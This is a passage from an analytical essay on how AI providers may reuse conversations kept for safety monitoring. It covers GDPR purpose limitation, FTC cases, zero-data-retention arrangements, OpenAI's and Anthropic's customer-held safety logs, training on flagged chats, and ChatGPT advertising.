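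A provider can also avoid the compatibility test by announcing several purposes at the start, because the test applies only when the new purpose differs from the original ones. OpenAI tells European users from the outset that it uses their content both to prevent misuse and to improve its services. It could therefore argue that training on a chat involves no change of purpose, provided the user hasn't opted out.

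This argument is strong for an ordinary chat but much weaker for one the user has deleted. If a provider keeps a deleted chat only because a classifier flagged it, preventing misuse is the only purpose that still justifies keeping it. Training a commercial model on that chat would look like a new use, even if the policy allowed training when the user wrote it.

A workable definition of safety purposes might cover detecting and preventing harmful use of the service, and testing and correcting the tools that do this. It would include training a misuse detector but exclude advertising and most general training, though a provider could still argue for narrow training that teaches the model to refuse a particular kind of request.

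### Broken promises in American law

The United States has no general federal rule of purpose limitation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, so its data cases often begin with what the company told its customers.

On 13 February 2024 the FTC warned on its technology blog that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) describes the post as part of a larger effort by the agency to oversee AI.

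The post cites two earlier cases. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, changed its privacy policy so it could share customers' data with third parties. In 2023 the FTC accused a genetic testing company of widening the range of third parties that could receive data it had already collected. According to the FTC, neither company notified the affected customers or obtained their consent. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) concludes that a company needs people's active agreement to make an important change that affects data it already holds. Silently changing the rules for that data is unfair, and breaking a promise to announce changes is deceptive.

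The FTC has also ordered companies to destroy algorithms they built with improperly used data. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos and about deleting their photos when they closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. It had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

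Deleting the model matters because a company that deleted only the data could keep most of what it had gained. The FTC's threat to order deletion is fairly credible for a fraud detector, which a provider could train again, but less so for a general model that was very expensive to train and that millions of people use. Both orders came from settlements, so they don't show how a court would decide a contested case.

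The American approach strongly protects the promises companies make about data but does not require them to make any. If a provider clearly told customers from the start that it reserved the right to use safety records for advertising, the FTC would find it much harder to show that the provider had misled anyone. Under the GDPR, even with clear notice, the provider would still need a legal ground for the advertising, and people could object to it.

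### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European rules may become more permissive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other laws. Member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

Their text includes a new Article 88bis on AI. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report on the text, companies could use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who would keep a right to object. Sensitive data, such as health information, could appear in training data only incidentally. A company that found it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it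 out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

Critics think these protections are very weak. In *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems and his organisation, noyb, argue that AI companies' profits would typically outweigh people's rights, even for chats written decades ago. They also say that the safeguards named in the text repeat existing duties. KIberblick notes that companies often rely on legitimate interests for training today, but that this is legally disputed and the new article would settle the dispute. Much would depend on how strictly regulators weighed companies' interests against people's rights.

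The proposal would leave open whether training on safety records must still pass the GDPR's compatibility test. A legal ground for training does not make training compatible with the reason a provider kept a flagged chat. *Digi* said that the GDPR's principles apply cumulatively, so a provider would presumably still need to pass the test. The provider might respond that Article 88bis is itself a law authorising the new use, which would make the test unnecessary.

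None of this was law in early December 2026. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position, though Germany objected mainly to other parts of the package. Negotiations with the European Parliament can't begin until it has its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy. On 7 December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that talks in Parliament had paused after a dispute within the EPP, the largest political group.

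### Vague purposes, weak enforcement and lost benefits

Critics of purpose limitation object that companies define their own purposes and will define them broadly. Christakis's proposal for separate controls partly addresses this. He found that at least two of the five providers he compared let a single click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button override a user's opt-out for the whole conversation. OpenAI's European policy likewise allows training on content if the setting is on or if the user gives feedback. Christakis wants an opt-out to survive that click. He also wants providers to separate safety, analytics and training in their settings and in what they tell users, and to keep a chat for the same length of time whether or not the user allows training.

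The bank employee might then leave analytics on, turn training off, and see a notice explaining the safety monitoring, which would have no switch. To honour those choices, the provider would have to label each record with its permitted uses and prevent its training team from retrieving records labelled only for safety. The provider would therefore have to decide which purpose each use falls under before it happens. It could still classify a doubtful project as "safety", and users couldn't check whether its staff obeyed the labels. Christakis says his recommendations need testing.

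Weak enforcement is a more serious objection. According to Bird & Bird, Digi's database came to light because a hacker found it and told the company, well over a year after it was created. A Hungarian court later annulled the authority's first decision, the firm reports. Outsiders might be unable to detect a provider's misuse of its own safety records. VentureBeat similarly criticized American enforcement, calling the FTC's warning late because Google had already changed its terms in July 2023.

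Supporters can answer that the GDPR makes the company responsible for demonstrating compliance, so it must be able to tell a regulator which records trained a model. The rule also gives employees a reason to refuse an improper request before any regulator hears of it. These are real advantages, but they work best when someone asks how the data was used, and regulators can investigate only a small fraction of what companies do.

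The benefits lost by limiting safety data to safety purposes depend on how narrowly the rule defines safety. The definition suggested here would allow the corrections to classifiers that helped job-seekers and *Dungeons & Dragons* players, and research gets separate favourable treatment. General training would lose some useful examples, although a provider could ask users for permission or pay people to write new ones, as Anthropic did to reduce needless refusals. Free services couldn't sell advertising based on safety records, but they could still sell it based on other information. For most purposes these losses seem modest, though they would be greater for a small provider that can't afford to commission its own examples.

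Purpose limitation offers much less protection against the state. The compatibility test allows new uses that a law authorises, and a provider may have to obey a valid court order whatever it has promised its users. If it keeps the bank employee's chat for two years to prevent fraud, a court could demand the chat at any time during those two years.

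## The case for systems that leave nothing to reuse

A court can demand the bank employee's chat from a provider only if the provider has it. Supporters of this third view distrust both consent and legal limits because these work only while a company keeps its word, and the company may later face a court order, a fall in revenue or a new owner. They want to build safety monitoring so that the provider can't reuse the data, whatever it later wants or is told to do.

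The developers of OpenPCC, a technical standard for private AI computing, take the strictest position. In an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, they argue that the only way to guarantee that nobody will subpoena, steal or train on people's prompts is not to store them. They also want users to be anonymous, because payment records and the timing of requests can identify someone even when the text is hidden.

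Promises can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. Digi forgot to delete its test database, and Anthropic changed its consumer training default openly. But a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), so a ban on all storage would get in the way of comparing requests. Designers therefore have to decide where to keep that memory and who can read it.

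### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Zero data retention (ZDR) is the oldest answer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises approved business customers that the company won't store their text, that its staff can't review it, and that it won't train on it without permission. OpenAI's computers still process the text, both to answer each prompt and to check each exchange with automated classifiers.

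OpenAI's main exception is for images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires providers to report apparent material. This exception is narrow and hard to object to, although a reviewer could see an innocent family photograph if the scanner flags it by mistake.

Anthropic's exceptions matter more for reuse. Under its ZDR agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules. It may also store prompts and replies when needed to obey the law or combat misuse. If the bank had such an agreement, Anthropic could keep a fraud score for the employee's phishing email request without ever storing the text.

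ZDR also covers only certain products and features, so a customer can lose its protection by accident. Anthropic's agreements cover its API and tools that use the customer's API key, such as the programming assistant Claude Code, but not the workplace chatbot Claude for Work unless the parties agree otherwise. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through a separate file service until the customer deletes them. OpenAI likewise excludes stored files, saved conversations and fine-tuning (extra training that a customer orders for its own version of a model) from ZDR.

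A more basic weakness is that the provider can withdraw the arrangement. OpenAI reserves the right to end a customer's ZDR eligibility for a given model after written notice. It may then keep that customer's text in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. It may instead keep flagged text and have staff read it if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

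Anthropic has already used such a power. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' storage even from customers with ZDR agreements, which started the dispute that led to the systems described below. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30 days was still the default minimum for its most capable models in late November 2026, though eligible organisations could use ZDR for a limited time. A change like this affects every prompt the customer sends afterwards, but it can't expose earlier prompts, because the provider never stored them.

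### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across several exchanges while keeping the promises of zero data retention (ZDR). The consultancy Convective describes how the storage works in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, its summary of OpenAI's technical guide.

Suppose the bank uses this system. The employee asks for the phishing email, the model answers, and a classifier checks the exchange as usual. If the classifier refers the exchange for a closer look, or the system samples it, the system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. They expire there after 30 days, and the bank must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and each record's location, but no copy of the records.

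Automated systems then analyze related exchanges together. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff don't see the text, even when it is flagged. The bank receives the full alert and investigates it in its own systems. If it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can send the relevant text with an appeal.

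The bank can also control the encryption keys. Convective reports that when customer-managed keys are switched on, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. This implies that they can be off, and the protection would then depend more on who can get into the bank's storage.

OpenAI has also been developing a version that stores the content on its own infrastructure. In August it said that the customer would control the keys and that OpenAI staff would have no copy. Its developer documentation now offers "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", in which OpenAI holds encrypted logs and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. The description doesn't specify who holds the keys, which matters to anyone worried about court orders. If OpenAI couldn't decrypt the logs, the legal exception would have little to apply to, so it may be a legal precaution or a sign that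 the company can access the text in some circumstances.

OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September. The technical details were not public when it previewed Private Safety Processing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI has since published the paper, and by 23 November its documentation was referring customers to one of the paper's appendices. OpenAI began introducing the system to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective.

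### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026. Here too, the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic runs automated systems over a "rolling window" of recent traffic, but the announcement doesn't give the window's length. The systems look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login.

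The flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. Many of the companies that Anthropic consulted work under strict rules about who may see legal advice, drug-safety reports or unpublished financial information, and they already have staff cleared to read such material. Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo, says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

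Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A company that moved its logs into its own account but didn't choose automated review might therefore still have Anthropic employees reading some of its flagged text. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data.

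| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage; in another version, OpenAI's | Customer's Amazon, Microsoft or Google storage, if the customer chooses this |
| How long it stays there | 30 days in the customer's storage | No period stated |
| Who holds the keys | Customer, when customer-managed keys are on | Customer, if it chooses this |
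| What the detector reads | Related exchanges, taken together | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the provider's staff receive | Category and severity of each alert | Not stated; flags go to the customer |
| Who reviews flagged text | Customer, which may share it with OpenAI | Customer, if it chooses fully automated review by Anthropic |
| Who pays | Customer supplies the storage; OpenAI's announcement gives no price | Anthropic charges nothing; customer pays its cloud company |
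| Progress by late November 2026 | In phased release since 22 September | In phased release; organisations apply for access |

In August, Gogia said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic's new system brings it much closer to OpenAI's position, but at the end of November the system was further from general use than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's application page for organisations, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, completing the form doesn't guarantee access.

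### The provider still runs the detector

Both designs can stop a provider's employees from reading stored conversations, but its software still has to read them to find misuse, and the provider decides what the software looks for. If a provider added an alert category for customers who seem to be building a rival product, encryption with the customer's keys alone wouldn't prevent it, because the detector would read the text as usual. There is no evidence that either company has done this.

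The alerts are also data that a provider could reuse. Suppose a system has ten categories and four levels of severity. Each alert then takes one of 40 values and carries at most $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits of information, which is far too little to reveal what anyone wrote. But a provider that received twelve severe cybersecurity alerts about one company in a month would learn something about that company, and might treat it differently when the company next asked for a new model or a discount.

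Metadata also remains. OpenAI distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes account details, billing information and usage statistics. A sudden rise in a company's use of a programming model could suggest that it is preparing a new product, even if nobody at OpenAI can see its code. The anonymity that OpenPCC's developers propose would reduce this problem but complicate safety monitoring, because a provider can't easily ban an account it can't recognise.

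Sai Deep Tetali, who leads work on private infrastructure at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a conference talk, that technical protections can provide stronger and more easily audited guarantees than policy alone. The talk's topics include confidential computing, which processes data in a part of a chip that the machine's operator can't look into, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software is running there.

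In a typical arrangement, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software, which changes completely if even one character of the software changes. The chip signs the fingerprint, and the customer's system releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches that of a version the customer has approved. If the provider secretly added a category to the detector, the fingerprint would change and the customer's system would withhold the key.

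This would largely answer the objection about a changed detector, if the fingerprint covers the detector's instructions as well as its program code. However, OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention attestation. Even with attestation, somebody has to judge whether the approved version is acceptable, and a classifier made of billions of numbers is much harder to inspect than ordinary code. Updates are also difficult, because a provider that discovers a new attack may want to change its detector within hours and can't wait for hundreds of banks to approve the change. Tetali acknowledges software updates as a challenge, along with appeals, security incidents and the question of which parts of the system people must trust.

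### Customers who review themselves

A bank has a strong reason to act on an alert when a thief uses its login. It has less reason if the suspicious activity comes from a senior manager or a profitable client, and a customer that is itself a front for fraud has none. OpenAI's design handles this better in principle, because OpenAI also receives a signal and can close the account. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores a flag. Anthropic might reply that it chooses which organisations are eligible, and that most of those it consulted have their own regulators.

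Gogia says that ZDR also shifts the work of investigation from the provider to its customers. A large bank can manage this, but a ten-person software company may have nobody to read the alerts.

For the employee writing the phishing course, review by the bank could be an improvement. A colleague in the security department may know about the course and dismiss the flag in a minute, whereas a reviewer at the provider would have to guess. But the bank now has a file of its employees' flagged and sampled exchanges. If the employee had also asked the chatbot about depression or joining a union, that exchange could be in the sample. Many employers can already log what their staff type, so the risk is not entirely new. Still, customer-held storage protects a company from the provider, but the company could use the records against its employees. A court could also ask the bank for the records.

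Attackers who spread their work over several organisations pose a different problem, because each organisation's storage holds only part of the pattern. An attacker might, for example, use one stolen login from a bank and another from a hospital. OpenAI gives coordination across accounts as a reason for its new system, but neither company's announcement explains how its detector would connect the accounts of separate customers. A detector could do this by pooling their data, but that would reduce the separation that customers were promised.

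Such systems also make safety research harder. Tamkin and colleagues found mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers by studying real conversations, and a provider that can't read flagged text will find such mistakes more slowly. Customers could send in examples of false alarms, though the most secretive customers probably won't. The provider would then depend more on consumers' chats, which it still holds, to improve tools that also serve businesses.

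### Consumers and "Sealed Mode"

Neither system covers ordinary consumers. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's system does not cover the Free, Go, Plus or Pro versions of ChatGPT, and that ZDR never did either. Yet consumers' chats are often the most personal. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote that a chatbot account may be among the most personally sensitive accounts anyone will ever have, and that privacy in the use of AI is extremely important to the company and to society.

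Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" to give consumers their own private setting. To leave nothing to reuse, the mode would have to prevent the provider from keeping a readable copy of the chat after answering. The separate controls and lasting opt-out he recommends elsewhere would not be enough alone.

The business systems are hard to copy for consumers because they rely on the customer to investigate. A consumer's phone could hold the encryption key, but a fraudster can't be relied on to investigate an alert about their own fraud. A provider could let its software close accounts on the strength of a signal alone, but innocent users would then have no reviewer unless they gave up their privacy to appeal. Or it could unseal a chat in defined emergencies, such as a threat to someone's life. Unsealing seems better to me than automatic closure for cases involving self-harm, but users would again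 be relying on a promise, because the seal would depend on how narrowly the provider defined an emergency.

Providers could also argue that businesses deserve more trust because they sign contracts and go through an approval process, while anyone can open a consumer account in minutes. This is a fair reason to monitor consumers more closely, but it doesn't justify using the resulting records for anything else.

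### What access logs and audits can prove

Customers can check some of these promises themselves. According to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, when a business uses its own encryption key with Claude, its cloud company logs every operation that Anthropic performs with the key. This log is better evidence than one Anthropic keeps, because Anthropic would find it much harder to alter. If a bank's log shows that someone decrypted files on a night when nobody at the bank was working, the bank can ask why.

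The log doesn't show what happened to the text after decryption, so a safety check and a copy made for a training team could look the same. Automated monitoring may also decrypt records thousands of times a day, so one improper use would be easy to miss. The log covers only data encrypted with that key, which excludes text the provider handles before encrypting it and any scores it stores elsewhere.

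Outside auditors can check the provider's practices. OpenAI displays badges for several standards, including SOC 2, under which accountants examine a company's controls over data, and ISO 27701, which covers the management of personal information. Another badge is for a self-assessment, which is much weaker evidence. A good audit can establish that the company limits access, that managers approve requests and that deletion software ran when it should have.

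Auditors usually test samples, however, so they can miss rare misuse. Suppose that staff opened customer data 10,000 times, 10 of them improperly, and an auditor examines 60 of those times chosen at random. The chance of finding none of the improper ones is about $(1-0.001)^{60}$, or 94%. Auditors also judge a company against stated rules. If those rules define "safety" to include training a general model, an auditor could find that the company complied perfectly, even though many customers would call the practice reuse.

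A customer can run its own crude test by putting an invented fact in its prompts and checking whether later models repeat it. If one does, somebody has probably trained on the prompts or leaked them. The customer learns very little if none does, because models don't repeat most of their training data.

People working inside the provider can examine more than a sample of paperwork. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors could ask engineers which teams receive safety records. But they would need access to the company's data systems to trace where the records go,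 which is a separate task from testing whether a monitor catches misuse.

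## Training models on conversations flagged for safety

Anthropic's consumer terms explicitly allow the company to train models on chats that its systems flag for safety, even if the user has opted out of training. If the bank employee had used a personal Claude account with training switched off, the request for a phishing email could still have become training data. A few words in Anthropic's policies determine what kind of model it could be used to train, and the company has changed those words more than once.

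### The older promise

In its *Privacy Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, Anthropic promised not to train on users' chats unless the user opted in, the user reported the chat to the company, or the chat was flagged for review by its trust and safety team. Anthropic could use flagged chats to get better at detecting violations and enforcing its rules, "including training models for use by our Trust and Safety team".

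A lawyer could have argued that this clause covered teaching Claude itself to refuse phishing requests, since that also helps to enforce the rules and "including" introduces an example without setting a limit. Most people would take the clause to mean a separate tool, such as a better phishing detector. The broader reading was easier to support because Anthropic said elsewhere in the same policy that it would detach flagged text from the user's ID and use it to train "trust and safety classification models and internal generative models". A generative model writes text, as Claude does, and only the word "internal" suggested that customers wouldn't be using it.

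Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect in February, changed the phrase to "trust and safety internal classification and generative models". The generative models now appear to belong to the safety team as well. This seems to narrow the phrase, so the wording hasn't grown broader with every version. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company's log of changes, doesn't mention the edit.

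An undated copy of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* on the company's website still contains the old promise, and readers could mistake it for the current terms. The copy probably predates June 2024, because it refers to an "Acceptable Use Policy", which Anthropic was calling its "Usage Policy" by then.

### Training by default

Anthropic ended the general promise with *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), which announced on 28 August that the company would train on consumers' chats unless they refused. Existing users had to make their choice in a pop-up by 8 October, a deadline first set for 28 September, to keep using Claude. The change covered new chats and any old ones that the user resumed, as MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported. It did not apply to business, government or education accounts, or to the API.

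Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, while Anthropic described it as giving users a choice. Both descriptions are fair, since every user had to respond to the pop-up, but the policy allows training unless the user turns it off.

Anthropic said the data would make its detection of harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats, and would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. A single setting covers both uses, so users can't contribute data to improve harm detection without also helping to improve a commercial product for free.

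### What the newer clause allows

Wheeler noticed in August 2025 that Anthropic could still process flagged content after a user opted out. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the wording of the January and July 2026 policies. Even after a user opts out, Anthropic "will use Inputs and Outputs for model improvement" when a chat is "flagged for safety review to improve our ability to detect harmful content". The other listed purposes are to enforce the company's policies and to "advance AI safety research". The exception was still in place in October 2026.

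Anthropic's clause on flagged chats has changed from "may use or analyze" to "will use". It no longer mentions the trust and safety team, and it now includes research and "model improvement", which in its ordinary sense covers improving Claude. In ConductAtlas's excerpt of the company's Consumer Terms, the corresponding phrase is "model training".

The clause is also grammatically ambiguous. The phrase "to improve our ability" may limit how Anthropic can use a flagged chat, so that any training must serve detection, enforcement or safety research. Or it may only give the company's reason for reviewing chats, so that Anthropic could use any flagged chat for any kind of model improvement. The narrower reading is more natural, because listing purposes would have little point if they limited nothing.

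Even on that reading, "AI safety research" is a broad category. In its current notice about model training, Anthropic describes research into what makes models more or less likely to give "harmful, biased or inaccurate responses". A model that makes fewer factual mistakes is safer, but it is also a better product, which people would pay for without thinking about safety.

The same notice contains the broadest permission. It lists chats flagged for violating the Usage Policy as a source of training data, alongside web pages and purchased datasets. Anthropic may use personal information from any of these sources at every stage, from pre-training, in which a model learns language in general, to building safety tools. It describes the resulting models as general-purpose, for tasks such as conversation, writing and coding. The notice's predecessor, Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024),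 covered data from outside sources and didn't list users' chats.

Other pages support a narrower view. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, a help page that describes the new setting, keeps the old wording about flagged chats almost unchanged, but calls the trust and safety team by its new name, Safeguards. The 2026 privacy policy still has the passage about "trust and safety internal" models. These passages may describe what Anthropic does now, or the company may not have updated them.

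None of these documents proves that Anthropic has ever used a flagged chat to improve the Claude that customers use. The newer wording permits this more clearly than the older wording, which never quite ruled it out. Anthropic may have chosen broad wording so that it could train Claude to refuse harmful requests, which most people would want. The commercial incentive to train on flagged chats is probably also modest, because they should be a small share of all chats and many are poor examples of what customers need.

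The July 2026 revision left the exception clause unchanged apart from its numbering, as ConductAtlas's side-by-side copy shows, although ConductAtlas's summary says the exception was expanded. Anthropic did change its description of a flag. In January, the passage about detaching user IDs covered text that might violate the Usage Policy. Since July it has also covered "harmful content", whether or not the text breaks a rule. Anthropic leaves this change out of its summary of the revision and tells users there that "you can control whether your conversations are used to improve Anthropic's AI models", which isn't entirely true of flagged chats.

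### How one chat can train several models

Suppose a reviewer decides that the phishing request was harmless. Anthropic now has a prompt $x$ and a label $z$, which is 0 for a harmless prompt and 1 for misuse. To train a classifier, developers typically adjust its parameters $\phi$ to reduce

$$-\left[z\log p_\phi(x) + (1-z)\log\left(1-p_\phi(x)\right)\right],$$

where $p_\phi(x)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the prompt is misuse. Here $z=0$, so the first term vanishes, and training lowers the estimate for this prompt and others like it. Claude's own parameters, $\theta$, stay as they were.

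The same prompt can also train Claude. Developers pair it with the reply they want, $y$, and adjust $\theta$ to reduce $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that Claude gives that reply. If $y$ is a refusal, Claude learns to turn down such requests. If $y$ is a realistic example email with notes on how to spot the tricks, Claude learns to help people who teach security courses. The calculation is the same in both cases, and a developer could honestly describe either as correcting Claude's safety behaviour. But training on the helpful reply also makes Claude more useful to banks, which pay to use it.

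A rule that confined flagged chats to separate classifiers would remove much but not all of this problem. Developers can use a classifier to help grade Claude's answers during training, so what the classifier learned from flagged chats would affect Claude even if Claude never trained on the chats themselves. An internal generative model could have a similar effect by producing thousands of artificial phishing requests, in the style of real ones, for Claude's training. A policy about users' "Inputs and Outputs" might not cover these artificial requests. Both techniques are feasible, but the policies don't show whether Anthropic applies them to the chats of people who opted out.

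Nobody could determine from the finished model alone whether it was trained on flagged conversations. Each training step combines small adjustments from many examples, and the parameters contain no record of which example caused which adjustment. An auditor would need records of the data used in each training run.

Removing the user's ID only partly protects privacy. Anthropic says it may reconnect flagged text to the user to enforce its rules, so it must keep a way to do that. The pasted complaint would also still contain the bank customer's name unless another filter removed it.

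It is also uncertain how deletion applies to copies made for training. Anthropic keeps flagged text for up to two years, but its notice sets no fixed period for training data and lists how long the resulting models remain in service as one factor. In August 2025 Anthropic promised not to use deleted conversations for future training. It is unclear whether that promise covers flagged copies of deleted conversations.

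### Innocent users in the exception

The exception covers chats flagged for review, whether or not a reviewer finds that the user did anything wrong. The earlier hypothetical case had 90 correct flags and 999 wrong ones. If 30% of those flagged chats came from people who had refused training, the exception would cover about 27 cases of misuse and 300 innocent chats.

A person's risk of being falsely flagged grows with use. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chats, someone with 200 such chats has an 87% chance of at least one false flag. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, the chance is 18%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that flags are independent. In reality, false flags would cluster among people whose work or illness leads them to discuss topics close to forbidden subjects, such as security trainers, nurses who ask about overdoses and novelists who write about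 murder. An opt-out would protect these people least, and would often fail to protect the chats they most want to keep private.

Developers need wrongly flagged chats to reduce wrong flags. If Anthropic excluded every chat that a reviewer dismissed, it would keep innocent users' chats from being reused but lose some of its best examples for correcting those errors.

Under a reasonable compromise, a company could train and test safety classifiers on flagged chats from people who have opted out, but could not use those chats for any model it sells. It would delete dismissed chats soon after making the correction and ask permission for any other use. This would fit the GDPR's compatibility test better. Anthropic's older clause came fairly close to this limit on which models could use the chats.

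### What other providers reserve

OpenAI's European policy makes training depend on the user's setting or feedback, but it lists preventing misuse as a separate purpose. Training a fraud detector on flagged chats could therefore count as preventing misuse, whatever the user's setting.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can consumers refuse general training? | Yes, in settings | Yes, in settings |
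| Can a safety flag override the refusal? | Yes, explicitly | Not one of the two conditions for training in the European policy, but preventing misuse is a separate purpose |
| Who decides? | Anthropic's systems flag the chat; the clause requires no finding by a reviewer | OpenAI's systems flag the chat; trained staff decide whether it breaks the rules |
| How long may the company keep flagged text? | Up to 2 years, with exceptions | No fixed limit |

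Anthropic's explicit exception is easier to criticise than a general statement about preventing misuse, but it gives users a warning that such a statement might not.

The lack of a safety exception in a company's terms doesn't mean that it protects flagged chats better. King and colleagues found that Meta gave users no clear way to refuse training, and a provider like that doesn't need an exception for flagged chats because there is no refusal to override.

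### Contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers

People can also read chats for reasons unrelated to flags. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes Project Lily, an OpenAI programme that the news site 404 Media uncovered. OpenAI pays contractors to read real conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes past uses and where the person may live. OpenAI says a filter removes personal information first, but acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers.

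Safety reviewers check whether a user broke the rules, while Project Lily contractors rate ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are used to improve models. OpenAI says users can opt out of model improvement, but they can't opt out of safety review. Anthropic told reporters that it also uses human review for users who turn on the model-improvement setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. Its exception for flagged chats applies whether or not that setting is on.

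Project Lily is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI reuses safety records, though it does raise the question of whether OpenAI tells users that humans may read their chats. When 404 Media asked where it does so, the company didn't answer, and it pointed to a help page only after the story appeared. Constantin argues that European law had already settled who must tell users. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that a company must inform people before it passes on their data, even if the recipient can't identify anyone. By the same reasoning, removing users' names from flagged chats wouldn't excuse a provider from telling them that contractors may receive those chats.

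## Using safety classifiers and age estimates to deliver advertising

OpenAI has promised not to show advertisements to children or beside conversations about subjects such as mental health. To keep those promises, it has to estimate users' ages and recognise sensitive conversations, which are also tasks for safety monitoring. OpenAI's documents show that it uses a single age-prediction system for both safety and advertising, but they don't identify the classifier that keeps advertisements out of sensitive chats. Advertising otherwise seems to need safety tools less than training does, because a company can match hiking boots to a chat about hiking without knowing whether the chat broke any rules.

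### How advertising reached ChatGPT

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States for logged-in adults on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. A labelled advertisement can appear below a reply. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a meal kit advertisement shown to someone looking for recipes. Advertisers don't see the chat and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. Subscribers to the more expensive plans see no advertisements, and free users can avoid them by accepting fewer messages and tools.

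On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that ads on ChatGPT would expand to 31 European countries within a week. Tens of thousands of marketers had already advertised on ChatGPT.

Reports disagree about whether these advertisements draw on past chats. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, wrote that the ads did not yet use ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, while OpenAI's launch post lists past chats among the information used. Whether past chats are used depends on where the user lives and which settings are on.

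In the United States, OpenAI can use past chats and memories to choose ads if both ad personalisation and memory are on. Without personalisation, it uses the current chat and basic details such as general location and language. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains how to turn personalisation off, which suggests that it is on by default. Advertisers may also tell OpenAI what a user has bought, according to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026). Because there is no general federal rule, users rely mostly on notice and settings for protection.

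OpenAI's European privacy policy, updated on 24 August, requires consent for personalised advertisements, which can draw on past chats. Generic advertisements use the current chat, location, time of day and device type, and their legal basis is legitimate interests rather than consent. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* had reported in June that only people who opted in would see advertisements, but the August policy requires opting in only for personalised ones.

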